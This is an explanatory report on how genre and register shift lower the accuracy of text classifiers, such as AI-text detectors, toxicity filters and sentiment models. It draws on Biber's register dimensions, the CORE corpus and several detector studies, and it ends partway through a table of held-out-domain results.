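# Genre and Register Shift in Text Classifiers: Why Accuracy Falls on Poems, Sermons, Legal Terms and Reviews, and How to Test for It

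## What are genre, register and distribution shift?

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into classes. An AI-text detector separates human writing from text generated by a language model, a toxicity filter separates abusive comments from acceptable ones, and a sentiment classifier separates favourable opinions from unfavourable ones. Most classifiers learn from examples: a developer collects texts, labels each one, and runs a training procedure that adjusts the program until its output matches the labels. The examples are often news articles, encyclopedia entries and forum comments, because these are plentiful and easy to obtain. Users may then apply the finished classifier to other kinds of text, such as sonnets, sermons, software licences or product reviews.

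A classifier that works well on one kind of text may not work well on another. A basic assumption in machine learning is that training and test data come from the same distribution, but *Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift* (Costache, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2026) notes that this often fails in practice. Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to train a classifier and the data it later receives. The paper mostly covers shift over time, as people find new topics to discuss. Shift can also come from a change in the kind of text, which can happen suddenly when someone applies an existing classifier to a new collection.

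### Genre, register, style and topic

In *Register, Genre, and Style*, the linguists Biber and Conrad treat the three terms in their title as perspectives on the same texts. A register is a variety of language that goes with a particular situation of use, including the purpose of the communication. Its linguistic features occur throughout a text and are frequent because they suit the situation. Friends talking face to face use many first- and second-person pronouns and ask many questions, since each is addressing somebody who can answer. A news reporter has no particular reader to address and seldom describes her own feelings, so those features are rare in her report. Both registers contain nouns and pronouns, but in different amounts, and very few registers have a word or construction that occurs nowhere else.

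The genre perspective concerns the conventions that structure a complete text. A genre marker may occur only once, often at the beginning or end, like the salutation of a letter, and it is there by convention more than for any communicative function. The numbered clauses of a contract are also genre markers, as are the line breaks of a poem, which occur many times but are placed by convention. The distinction matters for a classifier because almost any extract from a text will show its register, but an extract can easily leave out the one salutation or signature that identifies its genre.

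In Biber and Conrad's scheme, style, like register, concerns features that run through a text, but these reflect the aesthetic preferences of an author or a period rather than the demands of the situation. Topic is what a text is about, and it can vary independently of genre, register and style. A poem, a sermon, a set of licensing terms and a review can all be about wine. A text can also belong to one genre and use the register of another. For example, a corkscrew review written in a preacher's cadences is still a review, with a product, a verdict and perhaps a star rating, but its register is close to that of a sermon.

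Machine-learning papers often call any of these things a "domain". *Genres, Registers, Text Types, Domains, and Styles* (Lee, 2001) tried to untangle the terms. *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP* (Plank, 2016) called "domain" overloaded and proposed "variety" instead, and the survey *Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in NLP* (2020) repeats the suggestion. The loose usage causes problems. *What's in a Domain?* (van der Wees, Bisazza and colleagues, 2015) observed that most work on adapting machine translation to new domains had ignored the distinction between topic and genre. When the paper separated the two, topic explained only a limited part of the differences in translation quality across genres.

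The categories are also hard for people to apply. In *Can Humans Identify Domains?*, Barrett, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2024) hired 12 annotators to assign each of about 9,100 English sentences to one of 11 genres, with three annotators per sentence. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance level, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.53. When the annotators saw five consecutive sentences, agreement rose to 0.66, and the share of majority votes that matched the known source rose from 68% to 81%. All three annotators labelled the sentence "Is that all that's left?" as conversation, though it came from a work of fiction. Their answer was reasonable given so little text, and a classifier working on short extracts has the same lack of evidence.

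### The Corpus of Online Registers of English

To estimate how common a genre is, we need a sample that nobody selected by genre. For English web pages, the Corpus of Online Registers of English (CORE) comes closest. Biber, Egbert and Davies describe how they built it in *Exploring the composition of the searchable web*. In late 2012 they searched Google for very common three-word sequences such as "is not the", drew a random sample of the resulting pages from five English-speaking countries, and ended up with 48,571 documents. They recruited 908 raters online and had four of them code each document.

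In pilot studies, the researchers asked people to name the register of a page outright, and agreement fell below 50% in some cases. They then built a decision tree. A rater first decided whether the text was originally spoken or written. If it was written, the rater decided whether it was a discussion among several participants and, if not, what its main purpose was. These answers led to one of eight main registers: spoken, interactive discussion, narrative, informational description, opinion, informational persuasion, how-to and lyrical. The rater then chose a subregister from a short list. CORE uses the word "register" throughout, but many of its subregisters, such as "poem" or "review", are named kinds of text with their own conventions, and so are genres in the sense above. Biber and colleagues concede that the distinction blurs here, because web users can respond to both register and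 genre cues.

The table gives the number of documents for which at least three of the four raters chose the same subregister. The percentages are calculated from those counts, and news is included for comparison.

| Subregister | Main register | Documents | Share of CORE |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Poem | Lyrical | 54 | 0.1% |
| Song lyrics | Lyrical | 527 | 1.1% |
| Religious blog or sermon | Opinion | 461 | 0.9% |
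| Legal terms and conditions | Informational description | 103 | 0.2% |
| Review | Opinion | 1,145 | 2.4% |
| News report or blog | Narrative | 7,967 | 16.4% |

A developer who trained on a random tenth of CORE would therefore see about five poems and ten sets of legal terms. These estimates are low, because a two-vote rule could only raise the counts and the corpus leaves out pages with fewer than 75 words, which excludes many short poems. CORE also has no single category for religious text. It groups sermons with reviews under opinion, and prayers with poems under lyrical.

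Some registers have much clearer boundaries than others. Agreement between raters (kappa) was 0.82 for lyrical texts but only 0.36 for opinion and 0.37 for informational description. For 29.2% of the documents, the raters split between two or three main registers. Biber and colleagues call most of these hybrids, meaning texts that combine purposes, such as a film review that retells the plot. Their evidence is that only seven of the 28 possible pairs of registers were common among the even splits. This is suggestive, but the common pairs consist largely of the common registers, and vague category boundaries could produce a similar pattern. Either way, a scheme that gives every text exactly one genre will misdescribe a good part of the web.

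### Scores, thresholds and error rates

The classifiers discussed here have two parts. The first gives each text a numerical score, which is higher the more the text resembles the positive class (for example, machine-generated or toxic text). The second is a threshold. Texts that score above it get the positive label, and the rest get the negative one. Moving the threshold changes the labels without changing the scores.

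Suppose that a detector judges 1,000 texts, of which a language model generated 200. The numbers are invented.

| | Detector flags | Detector passes | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Machine-generated | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Human-written | 40 | 760 | 800 |

The false positive rate is the share of truly negative texts that the detector flags, here 40 of 800, or 5%. Recall is the share of truly positive texts that it flags, here 160 of 200, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are truly positive, which here is also 160 of 200.

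F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2PR/(P+R)$. It is 0.80 for the machine-generated class and 0.95 for the human-written class. Macro F1 is the plain average of the two, 0.875, so the smaller class counts as much as the larger one. Accuracy gives the larger class more weight, so a detector that labelled every text human-written would be 80% accurate, but its macro F1 would be only 0.44.

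AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is calculated from the scores themselves, not just the table. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive text scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the ranking, not on the threshold, so it can hide a genre problem. If every poem, whoever wrote it, scores 0.2 higher than a comparable piece of prose, the ranking among poems and their AUROC stay the same, but a threshold chosen on prose will flag many more human-written poems.

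### Genre shift as a change of mixture

Write $x$ for a text, $y$ for its correct label and $g$ for its genre. A collection of texts is then a mixture:

$$P(x,y)=\sum_g P(g)\,P(x,y\mid g)$$

$P(g)$ is the share of genre $g$ in the collection, and $P(x,y\mid g)$ is the distribution of texts $x$ and labels $y$ within that genre. Genre shift is a change in $P(g)$ between training and use. For example, the share of poems might rise from 1% to 50%. If it rises from zero, the training data did not constrain how the classifier would score a poem.

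Error rates mix in the same way. The overall false positive rate is the average of the rates within each genre, weighted by each genre's share of the truly negative texts. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of human-written news and 30% of human-written poems (invented figures again), its false positive rate is 2.3% on a test set whose human texts are 99% news and 1% poems, and 16% on an even mix. The detector is the same in both cases, and a published figure of 2.3% would be correct for the first test set.

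Datasets often contain no text at all from some genres. Plank's chart of treebanks, which are collections of sentences with grammatical analyses, shows news text for nearly every language. Only four languages, none of them living, have Bible text, and the chart has no column for poetry. Plank attributes the dominance of newswire mostly to historical coincidence and availability.

The mixture formula simplifies Plank's account, in which a dataset is a sample from $P(X,Y\mid V)$ and $V$ stands for many hidden factors: genre, topic, the age of the writer, dialect and others that nobody has listed. The formula keeps only genre and assumes that the distribution within each genre is fixed. Her experiments show how badly this assumption can fail. She trained part-of-speech taggers, programs that label each word as a noun, verb and so on, on the *Wall Street Journal*. Her best tagger labelled 97.9%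 of words correctly on further text from that newspaper, 92.2% on emails, 92.3% on one sample of Twitter posts and only 67.2% on another. Words absent from the training data made up 28% of the first Twitter sample and 52% of the second. The label "Twitter" was too coarse to predict the tagger's accuracy, and "poem" may be too coarse as well if one collection holds Victorian sonnets and another holds song-like verse from last year.

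### Changes in texts, label frequencies and meaning

A change of genre can alter the joint distribution of texts and labels in several ways, and statisticians name them by what stays fixed.

In covariate shift, the distribution of texts, $P(x)$, changes, but the relation between a text and its label, $P(y\mid x)$, stays the same. An example is applying an AI-text detector trained on essays to poems, as long as any given text is as likely to be machine-made as it was before. The detector makes errors because it learned its rule from essays, and its training data had no examples like the poems.

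In label shift, the class frequencies $P(y)$ change, but the distribution of texts within each class, $P(x\mid y)$, stays the same. Suppose a shop trains a classifier to find unfavourable reviews, using equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable ones, and it has 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate. If only one in ten live reviews is unfavourable, recall and the false positive rate stay the same, but precision falls from 90% to 50% and macro F1 from 0.90 to 0.79. Comparing macro F1 across two genres with different label frequencies will show a similar drop even if the classifier separates the classes equally well in both.

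Concept shift is a change in $P(y\mid x)$: the same words deserve a different label. "Sinners like you will burn in hell" is abuse when one forum user posts it at another, and it may be ordinary doctrine in a sermon. A change of mixture is enough to produce this, even if neither genre changes internally, because

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_g P(g\mid x)\,P(y\mid x,g)$$

Suppose annotators would call the sentence toxic in 90% of its forum appearances and 5% of its sermon appearances. The chance that it is toxic is then about 86% in a collection where forums supply 95% of its appearances and sermons supply the rest, but 13.5% in a collection where forums supply only 10%. A classifier that receives only the sentence must give it the same score in both collections, so no single threshold can be right for both.

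Real changes of genre usually combine these shifts. If you move a toxicity filter from forum comments to legal terms, the vocabulary changes and toxic texts almost disappear. When the sample contains no toxic texts, recall is undefined, but you can still measure the false positive rate.

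## Which features of a text change with its genre?

Registers differ mainly in how often features occur, so linguists compare them by counting. Many features vary together, which makes comparing them one at a time redundant. A text with many contractions, for example, usually has many pronouns and few long words. Multidimensional analysis, which the linguist Douglas Biber developed in the 1980s, finds these groups of features and gives each text one score per group.

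### How multidimensional analysis works

Biber's first book-length study, published in 1988, used about 500 written texts in 15 categories, 87 spoken texts and a set of letters, according to the University of Bamberg's *Dimensions of English*. A program counted 67 features in each text, most of them grammatical, such as past-tense verbs, contractions and prepositions. Longer texts tend to contain more of each feature, so the analyst converts each count to a rate, usually per 1,000 words. For example, 12 past-tense verbs in a 400-word text give a rate of 30 per 1,000 words.

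The next step is factor analysis, a statistical method used to look for a few underlying variables, called factors, that would account for the correlations between features across all the texts. Each feature has a loading on each factor, which measures how closely the two are related. On Biber's first factor, contractions have a loading of 0.90 and nouns have a loading of −0.80. The opposite signs mean that texts with many contractions tend to have few nouns. Analysts ignore weak loadings. Lancaster University's online tool, for example, uses only those above 0.35 or below −0.35.

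Each text then needs a score on each factor. Nouns are far more common than questions, so a sum of raw rates would mostly measure nouns. To give every feature the same scale, the analyst subtracts the feature's mean across the corpus and divides by its standard deviation:

$$z_{ij}=\frac{f_{ij}-m_j}{s_j}$$

Here $f_{ij}$ is the rate of feature $j$ in text $i$, and $m_j$ and $s_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of that feature. The text's score is the sum over the features with positive loadings minus the sum over those with negative loadings:

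$$D_i=\sum_{j\in\text{positive}}z_{ij}-\sum_{j\in\text{negative}}z_{ij}$$

In an invented example, a corpus averages 40 past-tense verbs per 1,000 words, with a standard deviation of 30, so a text with 70 per 1,000 gains one point from this feature. The loading determines whether a feature is added, subtracted or left out, but not its weight. A feature that loads on several factors counts only toward the score for the factor where its loading is strongest.

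Finally, the analyst works out what the features on each factor have in common and names the factor, which linguists then call a dimension. Choosing the name takes judgement, although the scores are calculated mechanically.

### Biber's dimensions

Dimension 1 runs from involved to informational production. The involved end includes first- and second-person pronouns, contractions, present-tense verbs, questions, and verbs for mental states such as "think". The informational end includes nouns, long words, prepositions, adjectives placed before a noun, and a varied vocabulary. Biber and Egbert (2024), in *Exploring Fictional Styles along Universal Dimensions of Register Variation*, attribute the contrast to the text's purpose and the time available to produce it. Someone on the telephone has no time to pack information into noun phrases, while someone drafting an official report has time to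 revise. Telephone conversations score above 35 and official documents score about −18. Register accounts for 84.3% of the variance in the scores.

Dimension 2 separates narrative from non-narrative texts. Past-tense verbs have the highest loading (0.90), followed by third-person pronouns (0.73), perfect forms such as "had given" (0.48), and verbs of speaking such as "say" (0.43). Every kind of fiction in the study scores above 5.

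The next three dimensions rest on fewer features. Dimension 3 measures how explicitly a text identifies what it refers to. Relative clauses and nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "termination") indicate more explicit reference, while words like "here" and "now" indicate less. Dimension 4 measures overt persuasion through modal verbs, infinitives and conditionals. Dimension 5 measures abstract style, mainly through passives.

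The table shows approximate mean scores, read from the charts of the 1988 results, for the registers closest to sermons, legal terms and reviews.

| Dimension | Religion | Prepared speeches | Official documents | Press reviews |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1. Involved (+) or informational (−) | −7 | 2 | −18 | −14 |
| 2. Narrative (+) or non-narrative (−) | −1 | 1 | −3 | −2 |
| 3. Explicit (+) or situation-dependent (−) reference | 4 | 0 | 7 | 4 |
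| 4. Overt persuasion (+) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| 5. Abstract (+) or non-abstract (−) style | 1 | −2 | 5 | 1 |

These registers don't exactly match the genres in this report. A sermon is both a religious text and a prepared speech, so it probably falls between the first two columns. The official documents include reports, such as one on how many dentistry candidates passed an examination, which are quite different from a software licence. Press reviews are written by journalists who have editors, and I expect a customer's review to be much more involved. The study has no category for poetry.

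The scores also vary within a register. Biber and Egbert note that later studies found much the same first dimension within legal writing, research articles and novels. Among research articles, theoretical philosophy is at the involved end and quantitative physics at the other. The mix of statutes, contracts and consumer terms in a collection labelled "legal" could therefore shift its scores a long way. The involved and narrative dimensions recur in other languages, including Spanish, Korean and Somali, but the full set of dimensions is less consistent across languages. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) describes a Czech analysis with 121 features and eight dimensions.

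### Four genre profiles

Biber's scores omit many of the features that distinguish poems and contracts from other texts. The following profiles combine his results with the familiar conventions of each genre, so they describe tendencies rather than measured averages.

**Pronouns and tense.** Reviewers call themselves "I" and often address the next buyer as "you". They use the past tense for what happened and the present for their verdict. Preachers address a congregation as "you" and include themselves in "we", and they move between biblical narrative in the past tense and its lesson in the present. Contracts often name the parties ("the Licensee") instead of using personal pronouns, although many consumer terms define "you" and "we" and use them throughout. Contracts are mostly in the present tense, since they set out rules. Lyric poems commonly have a first-person speaker but no conventional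 tense.

**Modals and nominalisations.** Legal drafters use "shall" for duties and "may" for permissions. Scripture also uses "shall" in many commands. "Thou shalt not steal" has the same grammar as "The Licensee shall not sublicense the Software", so a count of modals alone would not separate scripture from legal terms. Software usually finds nominalisations by endings such as "-tion", "-ment", "-ness" and "-ity", so it also counts "indemnification" and "salvation" as the same feature. Reviews and most poems contain fewer of these words.

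**Sentence length and vocabulary.** Legal sentences are often long because they state a rule with its conditions and exceptions. Sentences in older translations of scripture can be just as long, but they tend to join short clauses with "and". Reviewers write short sentences and fragments ("Total waste of money"). In verse, a sentence may run through several lines, and some poets use no punctuation, so a program cannot tell where sentences end. Contracts have many nouns and long words, which usually accompany a varied vocabulary in informational texts, but their vocabulary is less varied because a drafter who has defined "the Software" repeats the term instead of using a synonym.

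**Archaic forms and word order.** The King James Bible has "unto", "saith" and "ye", and older legal documents have "witnesseth" and "hereinafter". Poets also rearrange sentences to suit metre or emphasis. Keats wrote "Much have I travell'd in the realms of gold", where prose would usually have "I have travelled much". Both features depend heavily on when the text was written. A recent sermon may contain archaic words only where it quotes scripture, and most contemporary free verse has neither feature.

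**Layout and length.** Poems have line breaks, scripture has verse numbers, contracts have numbered clauses and capitalised terms, and many reviews have star ratings. Text length also varies. In the collection that Alkiek, Zhu and colleagues (2025) assembled for *Neurobiber*, Amazon reviews average 143 tokens (words or pieces of words) and news articles 609. A Shakespearean sonnet has about 140 syllables, so usually fewer than 130 words, while a contract can have many thousands.

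### One complaint in four genres

To see how much the counts can change while the message stays the same, take the complaint "this kettle leaked after two days; do not buy it". A customer might write this review:

> I bought this kettle last week and it leaked after two days. I checked the lid and I tightened it, but the water still came out of the bottom and ran all over my worktop. Really disappointed. It looked great in the photos, but don't buy it. You'll regret it.

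A preacher with a taste for the King James Bible could put it this way:

> Brothers and sisters, we put our trust in this kettle, and behold, after two days it leaked. So it is with every vessel that men have made, for the brightness is on the outside and the weakness is within. Therefore I say unto you, buy it not, and ye shall be spared our tribulation.

In a legal clause, it becomes:

> The Customer acknowledges that the Kettle, following two days of operation in accordance with the Documentation, exhibited leakage constituting a material defect, and any person in receipt of this notification shall refrain from the acquisition or procurement of the Kettle and may not appoint an agent for that purpose.

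And in a short poem:

> Two days it held, my kettle bright,  
> and sang the morning in,  
> then wept upon the wood all night  
> through every seam of tin.  
> You, reaching for the topmost shelf  
> where still its sisters shine,  
> put back the box, and spare yourself  
> a kitchen wet as mine.

The table gives raw counts. Pronouns include possessive and reflexive forms, and nominalisations are nouns with one of the four endings above.

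| Feature | Review (50 words) | Sermon (53 words) | Legal clause (49 words) | Poem (47 words) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First- and second-person pronouns | 5 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Past-tense verbs | 7 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Modal verbs | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Nominalisations | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Archaic words | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Words per sentence | 10.0 | 17.7 | 49.0 | 23.5 |

All four texts are warnings against the same kettle, but apart from "the", "and" and "in", the only words they share are "kettle", "two" and "days". Neither "leaked" nor "buy" appears in the legal clause or the poem. A sentiment classifier that relied on "disappointed" or "don't buy" would detect the complaint only in the review.

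I wrote these texts to exaggerate the conventions, so the numbers illustrate the method and are not estimates of the rates in each genre. The texts are also too short for reliable rates. One more pronoun in the review would raise its pronoun rate by 20 per 1,000 words. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) consider Biber's features stable from about 400 tokens, which is nearly three times the length of the average Amazon review in the *Neurobiber* collection.

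### How well can a program recognise registers?

If these differences are systematic, a program should be able to learn them. The team that released CORE under an open licence tested this with BERT Large, a neural network already trained on a large amount of unlabelled text. The team trained it further on 70% of the corpus and tested it on 20%. A document could have several labels, since many web pages combine registers. The model reached an F1 of 68% and a PR-AUC of 75%. PR-AUC, the area under the precision–recall curve, summarises precision across all possible thresholds. Both figures pool the decisions for all registers, so the common registers affect both figures most.

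Results varied widely across registers, and the number of training examples explains only part of the variation. The model recognised poems well despite having few training examples of them, but did poorly on information blogs, for which it had many. This fits the fact that poems have strong conventions, while an information blog can be almost any explanatory page. The result for poems is less certain than the one for news because poems are so rare in CORE that the test set probably contained no more than a few dozen.

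BERT can process at most 512 tokens at once, or about 330 words of these documents. The researchers therefore compared extracts from different positions and found that the beginning was the most informative. When they trained the model on beginnings and tested it on later extracts, F1 fell by almost 10 points. Missing genre markers could explain some of this drop. Even two extracts from the same sermon may differ considerably in the features a classifier uses.

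Much simpler models can recognise registers too. Laippala, Egbert and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the role of lexis and grammar*, obtained an F1 of 74.5% with a linear classifier. That score isn't directly comparable with BERT's 68%, because they left out hybrid documents and used 26 subregisters. Their more useful finding for genre shift is that adding grammatical information made their models more stable, meaning less dependent on the peculiarities of one corpus. Many of the feature sets that had performed best in earlier work were less stable. Vocabulary was more useful for recognising some registers, and grammar for others.

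### Automatic tagging with Neurobiber

The accuracy of feature counts depends on the program that makes them. Alkiek and colleagues built two such programs. BiberPlus analyses the grammar of each sentence and applies handwritten rules to find 96 features, including Biber's original 67. Neurobiber is a neural network trained to reproduce BiberPlus's output. It runs up to 56 times faster than an existing open-source tagger and has a macro F1 of 0.97 on unseen text.

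That score measures agreement with BiberPlus, not with a linguist, so Neurobiber will have learned any consistent errors in BiberPlus's rules. Its seven training sources cover Wikipedia, books, Amazon reviews, mailing lists, news and Reddit, but none is a dedicated collection of poems, sermons or contracts. Inverted word order and forms like "saith" could easily cause errors in the grammatical analysis, as Twitter posts did with Plank's part-of-speech taggers. Anyone who uses these tools to study verse should check a sample by hand.

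Neurobiber also loses information that matters for register, because it records whether a feature occurs in a stretch of 100 tokens but not how often. All four kettle texts contain a past-tense verb, so the review with seven would get the same mark as the legal clause with one. Over a long document, the share of stretches that contain a feature recovers some of the difference. Even so, when Alkiek and colleagues applied Neurobiber to CORE, one of the two main patterns in the results separated discussion forums from technical reports and encyclopedia articles, much as Biber's dimension 1 does. They recommend BiberPlus for exact counts.

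### Human and machine writing within a register

Researchers can also use Biber's features to compare human and machine writing within a single register. Nieth and colleagues did this for conversations, introductions to academic papers, how-to articles, short stories and BBC news. They gave seven open models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, a description of each writing task, such as the title and abstract of a paper. In the basic setting, the prompts included no human text to imitate. They calculated the rates of the 67 features in 600 texts from each model in each register and compared them with the rates in human texts.

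Their measure of distance is the maximum mean discrepancy. In outline, it compares how similar texts are within each collection with how similar they are across the two:

$$\text{MMD}^2=E[k(x,x')]+E[k(y,y')]-2E[k(x,y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are human texts, $y$ and $y'$ are machine texts, and $k$ is a similarity score that is close to 1 when two texts have nearly the same feature rates and close to 0 when their rates are very different. If the two collections have the same distribution, the result is zero. Two samples of human writing from the same register were almost always within about 0.0025 of each other. In every register, every model's texts were further than that from the human texts, and giving the models up to three human examples did not close the gap. The Qwen models came closest to human writing on conversations, stories and news, and Apertus 70B came closest on academic introductions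 and how-to articles.

The researchers also trained a linear classifier, logistic regression, to tell human from machine texts using only the 67 features. When they trained and tested it within one register, AUROC ranged from 0.970 for stories to 0.999 for conversations. A single classifier for all five registers had an AUROC of 0.949 and an accuracy of 88%, compared with accuracies of 92% to 99% for the separate classifiers. This is probably because the difference between human and machine writing varies slightly by register, so one set of weights has to be a compromise. The high scores come from favourable conditions, since the same models and prompts produced both the training and the test texts. None of the five registers is poetry, sermons, legal terms or reviews. The method would also need changes for verse, because the researchers replaced line breaks with spaces in four of the five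 datasets.

Language models may adapt less to register than people do. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (Dentella, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared college essays with Wikipedia entries, using the frequencies of 27 common function words such as "the" and "not". The human essays and entries differed clearly. With one prompt, ChatGPT's essays and entries were indistinguishable on the main component of variation. With another, they differed, but less than the human texts did. The study covered only two registers and used GPT-3.5, now an old model, so it is weak evidence of how well current models adapt.

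The features that distinguish machine writing may cause problems for detectors because they also vary with genre. In all five registers, the models that Nieth and colleagues tested used longer words than people. With a few exceptions among the stories, they also used more nominalisations, more adjectives before nouns and fewer past-tense verbs. Each of these features may or may not remain useful for detection across domains, but official documents differ from conversation in much the same way. A high rate of nominalisations may suggest that a language model wrote a news story, but we would expect a high rate in a contract written by a human lawyer.

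## Why does a change of genre cause errors?

A classifier trained mostly on one genre can score well by recognising that genre, and ordinary training doesn't discourage this. When the mix of genres changes, the classifier keeps using the same features. If the new genre shifts all the scores in one direction, a developer can correct the errors by changing the threshold. A new threshold won't help if the new genre removes the difference between the classes' scores.

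### How training rewards shortcuts

Suppose a developer trains an AI-text detector on 2,000 texts (the numbers are invented). Of the 1,000 machine-generated texts, 900 are reports and 100 are forum posts. Of the 1,000 human texts, 100 are reports and 900 are forum posts. The detector uses three features, each of which is 1 if present and 0 if absent:

- $x_1$: the text ends with an offer of further help. In both genres, 50% of machine texts and 10% of human texts do.
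- $x_2$: the text has many nominalisations. Every report does, and no forum post does.
- $x_3$: the text has an even number of words. Half the texts in every group do.

Logistic regression adds up the weighted features and converts the sum into a probability that a machine wrote the text:

$$s=b+w_1x_1+w_2x_2+w_3x_3,\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Training sets the weights to make the correct labels as probable as possible. In this example, the weights are $w_1=2.20$, $w_2=4.39$ and $w_3=0$, with $b=-2.79$. Nominalisations get about twice the weight of the offer of help because they predict the label better in this collection. The table shows the resulting probabilities.

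| | Offer of help | No offer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Report | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Forum post | 0.36 | 0.06 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector labels every report machine-generated and every forum post human. It is right 90% of the time, while a detector that used only the offer of help would be right 70% of the time, so training found the better rule for its data. But the rule fails when genre no longer predicts the label. The false positive rate on reports is 100%, as it would be on contracts full of nominalisations. If half of each genre were machine-generated, accuracy would be 50%.

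The remedy in this example is to train on 500 reports and 500 forum posts from each class. The weight on nominalisations then drops to zero and the weight on the offer of help stays the same. Accuracy on the original collection falls to 70%, but it stays at 70% on any other mix of the two genres in which half the texts of each genre are machine-generated.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes a spurious correlation, which is a property of the data, from a shortcut, which appears only when a model relies on that correlation. In the example, the link between nominalisations and machine authorship is a spurious correlation, and the weight of 4.39 makes it a shortcut. Individual words can also become shortcuts. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) fitted a logistic regression to the words of film reviews and found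 that the words with large weights included both genuine and spurious predictors of sentiment. It counts a word as genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect it to help determine the label.

A neural network could in principle learn the stable feature as well as the shortcut, but a strong shortcut slows this down because training adjusts the network in proportion to its errors. Suppose that a genre feature agrees with the label in a share $\lambda$ of the examples, and that the network has already learned to predict the label from it with probability $\lambda$. Its error is $1-\lambda$ on the examples that agree and $\lambda$ on the rest, which averages to $2\lambda(1-\lambda)$, compared with ½ if there were no correlation. For a simplified model, *Complexity Matters* (2024) derives that the network learns the stable feature at $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$ times the normal speed. That is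 36% of normal speed when $\lambda$ is 0.9, as in the example above, and 4% when it is 0.99.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a stronger result for a small two-layer network. The true label depends on whether exactly one of two inputs is on, but a simpler feature also correlates with the label. During training, the simpler feature competes with the true signal and eventually suppresses it. If the correlation is as strong as possible, the simpler feature always dominates in the end. These theorems concern artificial problems, so they identify a possible mechanism but don't show how strong it is in a detector trained on text.

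### Moved scores and lost separation

Suppose that in the training genre, a detector's scores for human texts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its scores for machine texts follow one with mean 4 and the same standard deviation. A threshold of 2.33 then gives a false positive rate of 1% and a recall of 95%. The table compares the training genre with three new ones at the same threshold.

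| Genre | Human mean | Machine mean | False positive rate | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Training genre | 0 | 4 | 1% | 95% | 0.998 |
| Both groups move up by 1 | 1 | 5 | 9% | 99.6% | 0.998 |
| Both groups move down by 1 | −1 | 3 | 0.04% | 75% | 0.998 |
| Gap shrinks to 1 | 0 | 1 | 1% | 9% | 0.76 |

AUROC stays the same when both groups' scores shift by the same amount. Raising the threshold to 3.33 for the genre that moved up, and lowering it to 1.33 for the genre that moved down, restores the original 1% false positive rate and 95% recall. When the gap between the groups shrinks, lowering the threshold raises recall but also flags more human texts. A recall of 95% would need a threshold of −0.65, at which the detector would flag 74% of human texts.

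The repair also requires knowing each text's genre, because using 3.33 for everything would reduce recall in the training genre to 75%. A change of text type can even reverse the gap. *When Personalization Tricks Detectors* (2025) found that a cue may indicate the opposite class in personalised machine text, which often reverses a detector's behaviour.

In *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox*, Morloher, Reschke and Mady (2026) found both kinds of failure when they tested three detectors on short news texts. They collected 1,199 human articles and had three open models, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, write 3,597 articles from the same headlines. They cut each text to about 150 words, ending on a complete sentence. The detectors were versions of the neural networks DistilBERT and RoBERTa. Two were trained on HC3 PLUS, a collection built around answers to questions by people and ChatGPT,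 and the third on artem9k, a more varied collection.

| Detector | Training data | False positive rate | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DistilBERT | HC3 PLUS | 0.08% | 46% | 0.896 |
| RoBERTa | HC3 PLUS | 43.4% | 99.7% | 0.806 |
| RoBERTa | artem9k | 0.08% | 48% | 0.995 |

RoBERTa trained on artem9k missed half the machine texts, although it ranked nearly all of them above the human ones. A lower threshold would have found most of them with few added false positives. RoBERTa trained on HC3 PLUS became worse at separating machine texts from human ones, so a higher threshold would have reduced its false positives only by missing many machine texts. DistilBERT seems to have had both a badly placed threshold and poorer separation.

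The AUROC of 0.995 may be inflated. Morloher and colleagues told the models to write as reporters for a neighbourhood app, while many of the human articles covered national news, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the results. The classifier may therefore have partly separated local from national reporting. They also suggest choosing a threshold on texts like the training data and then keeping it fixed. That would help if the default threshold was already wrong for the training data, but it can't correct a shift in scores that appears only in the new genre.

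### A test on ten held-out domains

*A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test on MAGE, a benchmark of human and machine texts from ten sources, called text domains. Thirty models from seven families generated the machine texts by continuing the first 30 words of human texts. A program calculated 284 linguistic features for each text, including measures of parts of speech, sentence structure, emotion words and named entities. The classifier was a linear support vector machine, which adds up weighted features much as logistic regression does.

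The researchers first trained and tested a separate classifier on each domain. They then trained on nine domains and tested on the tenth. The table gives macro F1 for both settings.

| Domain | Kind of text | Same domain | Held out | Change (points) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ROCStories | Stories | .931 | .698 | −23.3 |
| HellaSwag | Commonsense reasoning | .957 | .745 | −21.2 |
| TLDR | News | .916 | .713 | −20.3 |
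| SQuAD | General knowledge | .803 | .658 | −14.5 |
| WritingPrompts | Stories | .964 | .878 | −8.6 |
| ELI5 | Answers to questions | .876 | .819 | −5.7 |
| CMV | Opinions | .925 | .875 | −4.9 |
| XSum | News | .945 | .910 | −3.6 |
| Yelp | Reviews | .803 | .783 | −2.1 |
| SciGen | Scientific writing | .913 | .925 | +1.2 |
| Mean | | .903 | .800 | −10.3 |

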